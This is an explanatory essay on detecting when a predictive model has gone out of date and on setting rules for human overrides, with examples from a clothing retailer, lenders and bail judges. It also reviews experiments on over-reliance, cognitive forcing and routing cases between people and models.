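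Waiting for outcomes is usually a bigger obstacle than sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues count a borrower as defaulting after three missed payments in a twelve-month cycle. A lender needs about 150 loans to detect a doubling of its default rate from 5% to 10%. If it makes 200 loans a week, it has enough within a week, but it has to wait a year to learn how they turned out. By then it will have made another 10,000 loans using the same model.

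*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delays in receiving outcomes affect the monitoring of a model used in mental health. One detector was set to raise an alarm if the share of positive predictions that were correct fell. When outcomes were available immediately, it did so soon after the model began to get worse, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never raised an alarm during the simulation. Checks on 22 inputs occasionally raised alarms, but these were unrelated to how much had actually changed.

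An organisation can detect a change sooner by tracking early signs of the outcome its model predicts. A lender can count borrowers who miss their first payment, and a clothes chain can put a few long coats in several shops in September and see how fast they sell. But the link between the early sign and the final outcome can also change, as it did during the payment holidays of 2020.

If an expert can supply the right answer on request, the organisation doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest asking for answers on the new cases that look least like the old ones, to judge whether a shift is harmful. In their experiments, the number of answers needed was hundreds of times smaller than the number of new cases. This method works for tasks like identifying what is in a blurred photograph, but not for predicting loan repayment, because no expert can know in advance whether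 a borrower will repay.

### Overrides and reports from staff

Overrides can be tracked on the same day as the forecasts are issued. In the earlier audit, the buyers' override rate rose from 7.5% to 15% when the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. By the formula above, the retailer needs about 100 orders to detect such a rise, and two buyers with eighty lines each could place that many in a morning.

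Buyers can also cause such a rise. If the model is as accurate as ever but they start overriding 13% of right orders instead of 5%, perhaps after a bad season or a memo urging caution, the override rate again reaches 15%. The pattern of overrides can help distinguish a change in the market from a change in the buyers. If several buyers who don't work together all start cutting orders for long coats and leave other products alone, the market has probably changed. If one buyer starts changing every order, the cause is more likely to be the buyer. Even agreement among buyers can mislead, since they may all have read the same article saying that long coats are going out of fashion.

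A steady override rate is weak evidence that the model is still accurate. If buyers have become deferential and override only 10% of wrong orders and 2% of right ones, the same fall in accuracy would raise their override rate from 2.8% to just 5.2%, and the retailer would need about 365 orders to notice. If managers set a target for agreement with the model, the rate may not move at all. Someone also has to add up the overrides. The call workers in Allegheny County departed from many faulty scores one at a time, but it seems they didn't discover the fault those scores had in common.

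Complaints are even less reliable, because they come only from people who know something has gone wrong and think it worth mentioning. A refused borrower may write in, but a shopper who wanted a short jacket and found only long coats leaves without complaining. The number of complaints also rises when a firm makes complaining easier or when a newspaper runs a story about the firm.

Shop staff can provide better evidence if the retailer asks them for the same short report every week, such as how many customers tried on a long coat and how many bought one. Counts are more useful than impressions because the buyer can compare them with last year's. Collecting them takes staff time, so the retailer might ask only a dozen shops.

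### Somebody to investigate the alarm

An alarm is of little use unless a named person receives it and can find out what caused it. Leest and colleagues report that this job often falls to on-call engineers, who look after models that other teams built and may know little about the market. In earlier interviews they cite, an engineer complained about the number of alerts and about not knowing enough to tell when to act. For the coats, an analyst working with someone from the buying team, who can ring the shops, would be a better choice.

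Leest and colleagues propose preparing for alarms by asking marketing, product and other staff which events could disrupt the model. For each event, the firm records how the inputs would probably change, how long the change would last and what to do about it. When an alarm goes off, software ranks the recorded events by how well they fit the new data. The researchers have tried this method only on simulated events, and it can't identify an event that nobody thought of. But even a simple list (a mild autumn, a rival's sale, a coat in a popular television series) would give the person who receives the alarm some possible causes to check first.

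Software can also display the data so that people can see for themselves what has changed. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to compare old and new collections of face photographs. The collections differed in glasses, smiles and neckties in one task, and in hats and facial hair in the other. The best of four displays let people pick a suspicious new photograph and see similar old and new ones side by side. With it, participants found 53% of the changes in the first task and 70% in the second, and named an average of 0.5 and 0.9 changes that weren't there. With the worst display, participants found just over a quarter of the changes in the first task and named an average of 1.8 false ones.

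These results are modest given that people are used to looking at faces, and changes in a table of loan applicants would probably be harder to detect. Both tasks contained real changes, so the study doesn't show what people would report if nothing had changed.

Most alarms may be false. Suppose a retailer tests 70 recent orders from each of twenty product groups every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. It will get about one false alarm a month, or twelve a year. If tastes really change in two of the groups each year, at most one alarm in seven is genuine, and an analyst who ignored every alarm would usually be right. Each false alarm also takes time to investigate and may lead to unnecessary retraining.

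The retailer could reduce the chance of a false alarm in each test to 0.25%, or about one false alarm every twenty months. But with the same 70 orders, the test would then catch a doubling of errors only about half the time. Singh describes the same trade-off, though his tables show as many false alarms with the stricter thresholds as with the standard ones. More false alarms are worth tolerating when missing a shift would do more harm. For the invented retailer, alarms reduced errors slightly even when 70% of them were false.

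### Retraining after a break

Once the retailer is sure that tastes have changed, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. Retraining is seldom urgent in ordinary times. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting methods on sales from Walmart and 46 other retailers, most of them online, and found that retraining less often kept forecasts about as accurate and cut computing costs. But this result is an average over thousands of products, so it is weak evidence about a single product whose sales suddenly collapse.

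After a sudden break, nearly all the available data come from before it. Suppose the chain sold 400 long coats in each of five winters and 150 in each winter after that, and that its model forecasts the average of the last five winters. The retrained model forecasts 350 after the first bad winter and 300 after the second. It doesn't reach 150 until after the fifth.

A model that used only the latest winter would forecast 150 straight away, but it would be less accurate in stable years. If sales typically vary by 60 coats around a steady average, a model that uses five winters has a typical forecast error of about 66 coats, compared with about 85 for a model that uses one.

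The new data can also mislead. If the chain orders 400 long coats and clears 250 of them at half price in February, it records 400 sales, and a model that ignores price will forecast as much demand for long coats as before.

A lender has to wait for outcomes before it can begin to retrain its model. Solozobov notes that regulated firms then need additional time to test and approve the new model.

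The best response in the meantime depends on how long the change will last. Leest and colleagues suggest bringing back an earlier version of the model if the same change has happened before, and temporarily using a simpler model if the change will soon pass. For a lasting change, Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend collecting new data mainly on the kinds of case where the link between facts and outcomes has changed most. The chain could run its September trials mostly on ankle-length coats, since its forecasts for the other three lengths are still as accurate as before.

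## Setting the rules for overriding

Until a retrained model reflects the change in taste, the clothes chain can keep its long-coat orders down only by letting buyers override the model. But the hiring managers and bail judges described earlier mostly got worse results when they overrode their models. Field experiments at retailers and lenders help to explain when overrides work by comparing different kinds of product, customer and staff.

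### Who may override

About a tenth of bail judges in one city were more accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and Angelova and colleagues found that these judges' overrides were also fairer. An organisation would need to see many decisions from each person before it could restrict overriding to people like these. Suppose one buyer in ten is good, meaning that 60% of her overrides are justified, compared with 40% for the rest. A buyer with eighty lines makes about six overrides a season. Among buyers who get at least five of their six right, only about 39% are good. If each buyer made 100 overrides and had to get at least 50 right to pass, about 80% of those who passed would be good, but making 100 overrides would take seventeen seasons.

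A firm where each person makes few decisions could instead consider what people know and who puts pressure on them. AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' association, describes a study of an American car-parts retailer in which generalist analysts overrode the model more successfully than specialists in inventory planning. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* covers what appears to be the same retailer, where the model recommended what each store should stock. It reports that managers chose less stock than the model recommended in only 7% of overrides for company-owned stores, but in 37% for independent stores, in line with what the owners wanted. For the independent stores, managers often left out products that would probably have sold.

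Loan officers face similar pressures. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms, and then a randomly assigned officer interviews the applicant online and decides. They estimated what each loan approved in 2024 would have earned on the AI's terms, and found that the officers' changes added profit on average. The changes added less when an officer had a conflict of interest, such as coming from the borrower's home town or having approved fewer loans than colleagues. These conflicts were associated with profits lower by roughly 0.6 to 1 percentage point of the amount lent. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it doesn't show how well officers chose whom to refuse.

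### In which cases

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) tested overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and the company's buyers, or merchants, rejected more than half of these recommendations. For a year, the retailer followed the merchants' decisions in most stores and the software's in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

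The merchants' overrides lowered profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. New parts have little sales history for the software to learn from, but merchants hear from suppliers how those parts are selling to car dealers, who do most repairs while a car is under warranty. The overall effect was negative because most of the parts were mature or in decline.

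A second experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), instead let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the sales forecast that software then used to work out the stock. This raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation, the opposite of the first experiment's average result. Merchants may be better at judging demand than at turning it into a stocking decision, but the two experiments differed in other ways too, so they don't test this directly.

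The second experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The table shows the average squared forecast error (lower is better), from figures in Kesavan and colleagues' appendix. High earners are the products in the top half by gross margin in the previous year.

| Products | Software alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High earners | 2.55 | 1.81 |
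| Low earners | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The increase for low-earning products could be due to chance, but merchants' changes clearly lowered profit in two of the five lowest-earning tenths. The three tenths that had earned the most accounted for slightly more than the whole net gain. Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of low earners and 82% of high earners, so they wasted much of their effort. A firm could get at least the same benefit by limiting overrides to new products and the highest earners.

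Lenders can look instead for cases in which the algorithm's stated reasons seem to contradict each other. In a field experiment on loan evaluation, people and an algorithm together did better than either alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a small number of such cases. Evaluators who could see the reasons didn't override much more often, but they chose better cases to override. Frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

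### By how much

Evidence from sales forecasting suggests that a minimum size for overrides would be better than a cap, though many managers would feel safer with a cap. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies where planners adjusted figures produced by software. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, and small ones often made forecasts worse. A planner who halves a forecast usually has a reason, such as a cancelled promotion, but one who takes off 3% may only be tinkering. A minimum of, say, 10% would prevent this, though a planner who wanted to take off 8% might then take off 12% instead.

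Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. The researchers put this down to optimism. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports similar optimism in 30 million forecasts for a large European grocer, where planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average. But optimism isn't universal, as the independent car-parts stores show, so a firm should check increases and decreases separately.

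The grocer's forecasts came from a self-learning AI system. The companies in the older study more likely used simple software. Fildes and colleagues explain that such software commonly projects a product's past sales and leaves planners to adjust for unusual events. A planner can add less to a forecast when the model already accounts for next week's promotion.

A firm can also apply only part of an adjustment. If ε is the error in the software's forecast and η is the merchant's change, and neither is biased on average, the change alters the mean squared error by

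Var(η) + 2·Cov(ε, η)

The first term is the noise that any change adds. The second is negative when merchants tend to move a forecast in the direction that corrects its error. In Kesavan and colleagues' data, the first term was 2,361 and the second −4,130, so the merchants removed more error than they added. The useful part of an adjustment can be written as

b = −Cov(ε, η) / Var(η)

which for these merchants is 0.87. When they moved a forecast by 100 units, it needed to move by about 87 on average. If *b* is below one half, full adjustments make forecasts worse, but applying the fraction *b* of each one still improves them. The result is a weighted average like Dixon's, with a weight of *b* on the person's figure.

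This works only while *b* stays the same. After tastes change, the clothes buyer may be right to cut the long-coat order by the full amount, and a low *b* calculated from quiet years would discard most of her cut. She may also learn to ask for a bigger cut than she wants.

Some evidence favours giving people more freedom to override a model. Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) on trade credit, where suppliers let customers pay later. Half of the lenders received extra discretion to depart from an automated recommendation. They reduced credit risk more than the others did, especially for private companies without social media accounts, on which the system presumably had the least data.

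### What reason to record

The Chinese lender requires officers to explain each decision and record anything they learned in the interview. Chen, Cheng and colleagues searched these notes for information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why there was a lawsuit. Such information was associated with extra profit of about 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points of the amount lent. Officers added less when they asked for facts that the AI had already processed.

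If a form has only a "reason for override" field, buyers will write things like "market knowledge". It is better to list the model's inputs and ask buyers what they know that isn't among them. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) that support this. People tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used helped them see when their own information justified departing from its forecast.

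The form should also distinguish overrides made because the prediction seems wrong from those made to serve a different goal. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024), Kim, Glaeser and colleagues evaluated two algorithms that predicted which restaurants would break hygiene rules. One averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other also used Yelp reviews and machine learning. Both gave much better predictions, but decisions didn't improve because inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve their department's other objectives, without achieving better outcomes. For example, an inspector might skip the riskiest restaurant because it is across town. If that is a good reason, the department should include travel time in the ranking. Recording the override as a wrong prediction would make the model look worse than it is.

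### How results return

Staff can't learn from their overrides unless they see the results. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance campaigns at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended markdowns and managers could set other prices. Managers had paid more attention to stock and sales than to revenue, which the software was designed to maximise. After Zara changed the display to emphasise revenue, managers followed the recommendations more often and revenue rose. IESE Business School reports that feedback on revenue had the most effect on managers who had ignored the tool most. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* found that disclosing the algorithm's performance helped weaker managers most.

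Useful feedback on an override includes what would have happened without it. The car-parts retailer could see this in the stores that followed the software. A clothes chain could send the buyer's quantity of coats to most of its shops and the model's quantity to a random tenth, then show the buyer both results. Some shops would get the wrong number of coats, but the chain would see whether the model had become accurate again.

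Using the results to reward or punish staff is riskier. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began evaluating officers partly on the quality of approved loans. Afterwards, officers' extra information added more profit and conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more harm. Public scrutiny may also change decisions without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

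A recommendation can also protect decision-makers from blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even though the predictions of risk did not. Albright's results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake when the recommendation supports their decision.

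### Information or noise

Most of these results fit the idea that overrides make money when people have information the model lacks and lose it when people react to noise. The success with new products is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the software is also least accurate for them, so merchants might have beaten it with common sense and no inside information.

In the second car-parts experiment, the software was more accurate for products from large suppliers, with a squared error of 1.64 against 3.12 for small ones. Merchants still added more profit on products from large suppliers, perhaps because those suppliers told them more. Of the two explanations, this favours the information one, although merchants did not improve forecast accuracy significantly more for large suppliers than for small ones.

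People's extra information helps only if they act on it. The special-issue article describes a study of hotel pricing by Garcia and colleagues (2025), in which managers had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. They changed prices too seldom because leaving them alone was easier, and the lost revenue outweighed the benefit of their knowledge. Letting the algorithm set all the prices would have produced better results.

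An override is also easy to call "informed" once it has succeeded, so a fair test requires people to write down their reasons before anyone knows the result. The Chinese loan notes meet that condition, and they show a modest benefit.

### Why quiet years mislead in both directions

Field studies understate the value of overrides if the model worked well throughout the study. In the first car-parts trial, overrides gained 23% on new products and lost roughly 6% on the rest. At those rates, they would break even if new products brought in about a fifth of profit. A change in taste can make an old coat line behave like a new one, because its sales history no longer helps predict demand. If enough lines changed at once, buyers might start earning the firm money without changing how they override. The break-even calculation for the invented retailer depended on the share of shifted weeks for the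 same reason.

But people can use this argument to defend almost any bad record. A buyer whose overrides have lost money for six years can say that they will pay off when the market turns, and no one can prove her wrong until it does. Insurance also loses money in most years, but a policy specifies what it covers. For her overrides to count as insurance, the buyer should be able to say which changes they protect against, and her record should show that she overrides more when those changes happen, rather than adding 10% to every forecast regardless.

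Even in a quiet year, the model will fail on a few product groups, and the firm can check whether she did better on those. The firm should not treat her feeling that conditions have changed as evidence, because the weaker bail judges who became stricter after a shocking case may well have had that feeling too.

### Three regimes compared

A firm could let staff override freely, require a written reason, or allow overrides only after an alarm.

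| Regime | Main cost | Delay | Risk of discouraging correct objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Overrides that only add noise | None | Low, unless managers set targets for agreement |
| Written reason | Staff time, about five minutes per override | Minutes | Moderate, and highest when many orders are wrong |
| Only after an alarm | Running the alarm and investigating it | Until the alarm goes off, possibly months | High |

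If recording the reason for an override takes five minutes, a buyer who overrides six of her eighty orders in an ordinary week spends half an hour on the form. In a week when conditions have changed and she overrides twice as many, she spends an hour. The form therefore takes the most time when overrides are most valuable. Letting her give one reason for a whole group of orders, such as all long coats, would largely solve this.

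A form's effect on decisions depends on which overrides it prevents. With free override, the invented retailer makes errors in 11.5% of orders in ordinary weeks and 31% in shifted ones. If a form stops half of the unjustified overrides and a sixth of the justified ones, errors fall to 9.75% in ordinary weeks, slightly better than the model alone, and rise only to 31.5% in shifted ones. If the form is just a nuisance and stops a third of each kind, errors are 11% in ordinary weeks and 34% in shifted ones. The field studies described here did not compare decisions made with and without a form, so a firm should first try one on a random half of its staff.

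Banning overrides until an alarm goes off suits a grocery app that learns within hours whether the flour was on the shelf, but it works badly for coats, because the results arrive after the orders have closed. The ban also removes one of the fastest warnings, a rise in the override rate. Zillow likewise lost a source of warnings when it cut back its experts' checks. Staff may also be slow to use a power they rarely have. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, pharmacy managers with new authority over prices did not start using it for two months. A firm that restricts overrides this way should at least let staff record objections at any time, and count those objections.

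### A rule to start from

The written-reason regime seems the best default for the clothes chain, with free override after an alarm. Its rule might read:

1. Buyers may change the model's forecast for any new product and for the three tenths of products that earn the most. For other products, they may change it if they know a relevant fact that the model lacks.
2. There is no upper limit on a change. The software ignores changes of less than 10%.
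3. The buyer writes one sentence saying what she knows that the model doesn't, or which goal the model leaves out. One sentence may cover a group of products.
4. A buyer with a personal interest in an order passes it to a colleague.
5. A random tenth of shops receive the model's original quantity. At the end of the season the buyer sees both results, and managers do not use them to set her pay.
6. After an alarm, buyers may change any order in the affected group without giving a reason, until a named analyst has investigated.
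7. Any buyer may record an objection to any order, including one she may not change. The analyst counts changes and objections every week.

The thresholds are guesses that the chain should revise after a year. A lender could use most of this rule, but it can't split one loan between two treatments as the chain splits an order between shops. It would have to replace the fifth clause with a requirement to follow the model in a random sample of the cases that officers override, and to cap the size of those loans.

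## Arranging the work so that staff still judge

A buyer who sees a model's forecast before she has thought about the order may have no view of her own to compare with it, so the right to override the model is of little use to her. An organisation can ask her to judge first, explain the forecast to her, send her only some of the orders, pay her for thinking, or have her work without the model now and then. Researchers have tested most of these arrangements, though usually in short sessions, with people new to the task and a model whose accuracy did not change.

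### A judgement before the prediction

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table compares these designs with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

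| | No AI | Suggestion straight away | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong but, judging from the averages, lowered it from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Accuracy would fall by 2.6 points with a model that gets 10% of cases wrong and rise by 4.6 points with one that gets 40% wrong. These estimates are rough because each average is uncertain by a few points.

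The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait. Answering first also doesn't guarantee independent judgement, as the chess players described earlier showed.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this arrangement in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They took no longer to complete the task.

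Users dislike forcing designs less than is commonly thought. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found them more complex, but rated their willingness to use them often at 3.62 out of 5 on average, against 3.78 for immediate suggestions, a gap that could be due to chance. People who enjoy hard thinking clearly preferred immediate suggestions, yet they also gained most from forcing, following 57% of wrong suggestions instead of 77%. Across all the designs, people tended to handle wrong suggestions best when they liked and trusted the system least, so a firm that chose its ordering screen by a staff satisfaction survey could easily pick the one with the most over-reliance.

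If the clothes buyer takes two minutes to work out her own figure for each line, all eighty lines take her over two and a half hours. The chain could instead hide the forecast only for new products and for groups where an alarm has gone off, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which software predicts when forcing would help, but they did not test it.

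### Explanations and practice at finding errors

Software can also tell the buyer why the model forecasts 400 coats, in the hope that she will spot a bad reason. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. An explanation usually describes how the model used its inputs, so it can be accurate even when the forecast is wrong. If tastes have changed, for example, "last winter's sales were high and the price is unchanged" can still be an accurate account of how the model reached its forecast.

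Reading an explanation also takes effort, and people may skip it unless it makes checking quicker. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reports that people over-rely less on generative AI when its explanations are designed to help them verify its answers, when it expresses doubt in the first person, or when it critiques its own answers.

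Giving people only part of an explanation may also help, because they have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions in two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and one with 210 people correcting short texts. People can check their answers to both tasks on the spot, but the buyer cannot check a coat forecast that way. The nearest equivalent for the buyer might be a panel beside the forecast showing this season's shop reports and how the last ten forecasts for similar coats turned out.

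Showing people a model's mistakes in advance to curb over-reliance can backfire. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from software that was right 80% of the time. Between two batches of ten reviews, most participants did a "debugging" exercise on eight reviews in which the software had highlighted the words behind its verdict. They corrected the highlights, said whether the verdict was right, and then learned what they had missed.

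Average accuracy among those who did the exercise fell from 67% to 63%, although the researchers had expected them to become better at judging when to rely on the AI. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They were also slightly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. The exercise probably gave them too low an opinion of the AI, because its advice was wrong on half of the eight practice reviews but only a fifth of the real ones. Even before the exercise, participants thought the AI was right only about six times in ten. Some of the drop may be due to tiredness, because the comparison is between the same people before and after the exercise, and sessions lasted 51 minutes on average.

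An older experiment, *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), had a better result. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. They could check the diagnoses against instruments, whereas He and colleagues' participants had little but the text of the review. Training of this kind is therefore more promising where staff have something to check the aid against. It should include failures about as often as they really happen, unless the aim is to prepare staff for a change in conditions.

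### Which cases reach a person

A firm that can't get careful judgement on every case could send people fewer cases. In learning to defer, software decides whether a person or the model handles each one. It sends a case with recorded facts *x* to a person when

expected result of the person, given x − cost of the person's time > expected result of the model, given x

Part of the software, often called the router, estimates both expected results from past cases. It is therefore a second predictive model, and it can go out of date along with the first.

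Suppose the retailer's router has learned that the model gets 10% of coat orders wrong and buyers 20%, so it sends every coat order to the model. If ankle-length coats then raise the model's overall error rate to 20%, as in the earlier example, sending those coats to buyers would keep the combined error rate to 12.5%. But the orders look the same as before, so the router keeps sending them to the model. Buyers no longer see these orders, so they can't override the model's decisions either.

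Covariate shift is easier to handle because unfamiliar cases look different from the training data. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) took a router that assigns each case to a model or a person, and added a check that sends unfamiliar cases to a person. In one test, they trained the system on handwritten digits and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Simulated people handling every case scored about 43,100 points, and the model alone scored 6,100. Without the check, the router scored only 19,900 because it kept sending the model cases it could not handle. With the check, it scored 43,100.

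The check succeeded mainly by sending every photograph to people, so the system stopped using the model. The same happened in a test with sentences from biomedical journals that real people had labelled. With the smallest training set in that test, the ordinary router scored 327 points, worse than the people alone (425) or the model alone (347). In a third test, on artificial data with a milder shift, the check made results slightly worse.

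Gao and colleagues also used some cases from after the shift, whose results they knew, to set how strict their check was. A lender whose loans take a year to go bad would not have these. They assumed that the people were as good at the unfamiliar digits as at the familiar ones. That is reasonable for house numbers but much less so for a loan officer's first hundred self-employed applicants. And if self-employed applicants suddenly went from 5% to 30% of 1,000 weekly applications, the staff who had handled 50 of these cases a week would have 300.

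In conditional delegation, people inspect a model's output before it goes into use and write rules that limit it to the cases where they trust it. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tried this with a model that flags abusive comments online. Participants searched a set of comments for a word, looked at which of the matching comments the model called toxic, and decided whether to trust its verdicts on comments containing that word. The finished system acted on a comment only if it contained a trusted word and the model called it toxic. One practical reason for such limits came from a Reddit forum, where moderators had asked the researchers to turn off a version of their model because it raised so many false alarms.

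In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers wrote rules that made the model's flags more precise. When the model was trained on comments from the same community, the model with rules also beat a simple list of banned words. When it was trained on different data, the rules still improved it, but the list of banned words did better than the model with or without rules. People could find some of the cases where a badly matched model was still reliable, but evidently not enough to make it worth using.

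Delegation rules can also go out of date, because people write them after watching the model under the old conditions. But staff can read the rules, so they can correct them quickly. If the clothes chain's rule says "follow the model for coats of every length", a manager can exclude ankle-length coats the afternoon the shop reports come in. A learned router would first need new outcomes and retraining. This argument rests on how the two systems work, because Lai and colleagues compared familiar with unfamiliar data and did not follow one team through a change.

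With either method, a firm should have people judge a small random sample of the cases it has automated. Otherwise it will have no recent human judgements to compare with the model's.

### When to show the prediction and when to withhold it

For the cases that do reach a person, the firm still has to decide whether to show the model's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, have a method for making both decisions at once, which they tried on people checking whether statements were true. Let *x* be the probability the AI gives that a statement is true, and V(*x*) the share of statements people classify correctly when they see that figure. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, acting on them without a person is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The firm should automate when

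max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

For example, if the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time, involving a person lowers accuracy by seven percentage points. V combines everything that affects people's decisions, including laziness and distrust, so a firm can use it without working out which of them caused the drop.

The shape of V also shows whether making predictions vaguer to keep people thinking would improve accuracy. Suppose people are right 70% of the time when they see a prediction of 55%, and 90% of the time when they see 95%. If the firm showed them "about 75%" in both cases, they would have to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid a loss of accuracy. In the experiment, vaguer predictions reduced accuracy. People did put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, but the more precise information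 helped more than the lower effort hurt.

The best arrangement automated the cases where the model was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the model's prediction. Hiding the prediction in those uncertain cases worked almost as well, so almost all the gain came from dividing up the work rather than from assisting people. When people had to make every decision, showing them the prediction was clearly better than hiding it, and a three-level signal like a traffic light worked about as well as the exact figure.

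The researchers predicted these results from one round of the experiment, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result in another round. They had announced the arrangements they would test in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), where they planned for 2,000 participants to assess eight claims under each.

People gave the AI too little weight because they were too sure of their own judgement, not because they underrated it. The radiologist study described earlier, which shares two authors with this one, instead attributed the problem to too little confidence in the AI. This matters for training because telling people how accurate the model is would do little for those who already believe it but overrate themselves.

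All of this depends on the AI's probabilities being accurate. After a concept shift, statements that the AI rates as 95% likely to be true might be true only 60% of the time. They would still be automated under the rule, because its left-hand side is calculated from the AI's own figure. V might change too, since the researchers measured it when the figures people saw were reliable. A firm could reduce the danger by using recent outcomes to recalculate how often the 95% predictions are right, and by suspending automation in any group where an alarm has gone off.

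Involving people can add less accuracy when a newer model makes the predictions. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers substituted predictions from the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people but was barely more accurate than full automation. An organisation in that position would be keeping staff involved almost entirely as protection against change.

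Withholding the model's prediction can be right when the person and the model rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who, like the radiologists, count shared evidence twice. Seeing the AI's prediction always helps them when they share little information with it. When they share more, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a good enough one makes up for the double counting.

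A calculation for the buyer gives a similar pattern. Let *s* be the model's typical error divided by hers, and ρ the correlation between the errors. If she weights the two figures by their accuracy but ignores the correlation, seeing the forecast makes her less accurate when

2ρs³ > 1 + s²

Suppose an employee combines the model's forecast with her own, weighting each by its current accuracy but ignoring any correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, seeing the model's forecast never makes her less accurate. With a correlation of 0.5, it does once the model's error is about 1.5 times hers. If she is typically off by 20% and a shift in conditions raises the model's error to 40%, her error with the forecast is about 21%, slightly worse than without it. If she hasn't noticed the shift and still gives the model the weight of 0.8 that suited its old error of 10%, her error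 is about 34%. Failing to notice that the model has become less accurate therefore does much more harm than double counting the information the two forecasts share.

### Answering for decisions and earning a bonus

People may also think harder if they expect to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with a flight simulation in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong prompts than the others. It therefore matters what a firm holds people accountable for. If a buyer has to justify only her overrides, she is accountable for disagreeing with the model but not for the accuracy of her decisions.

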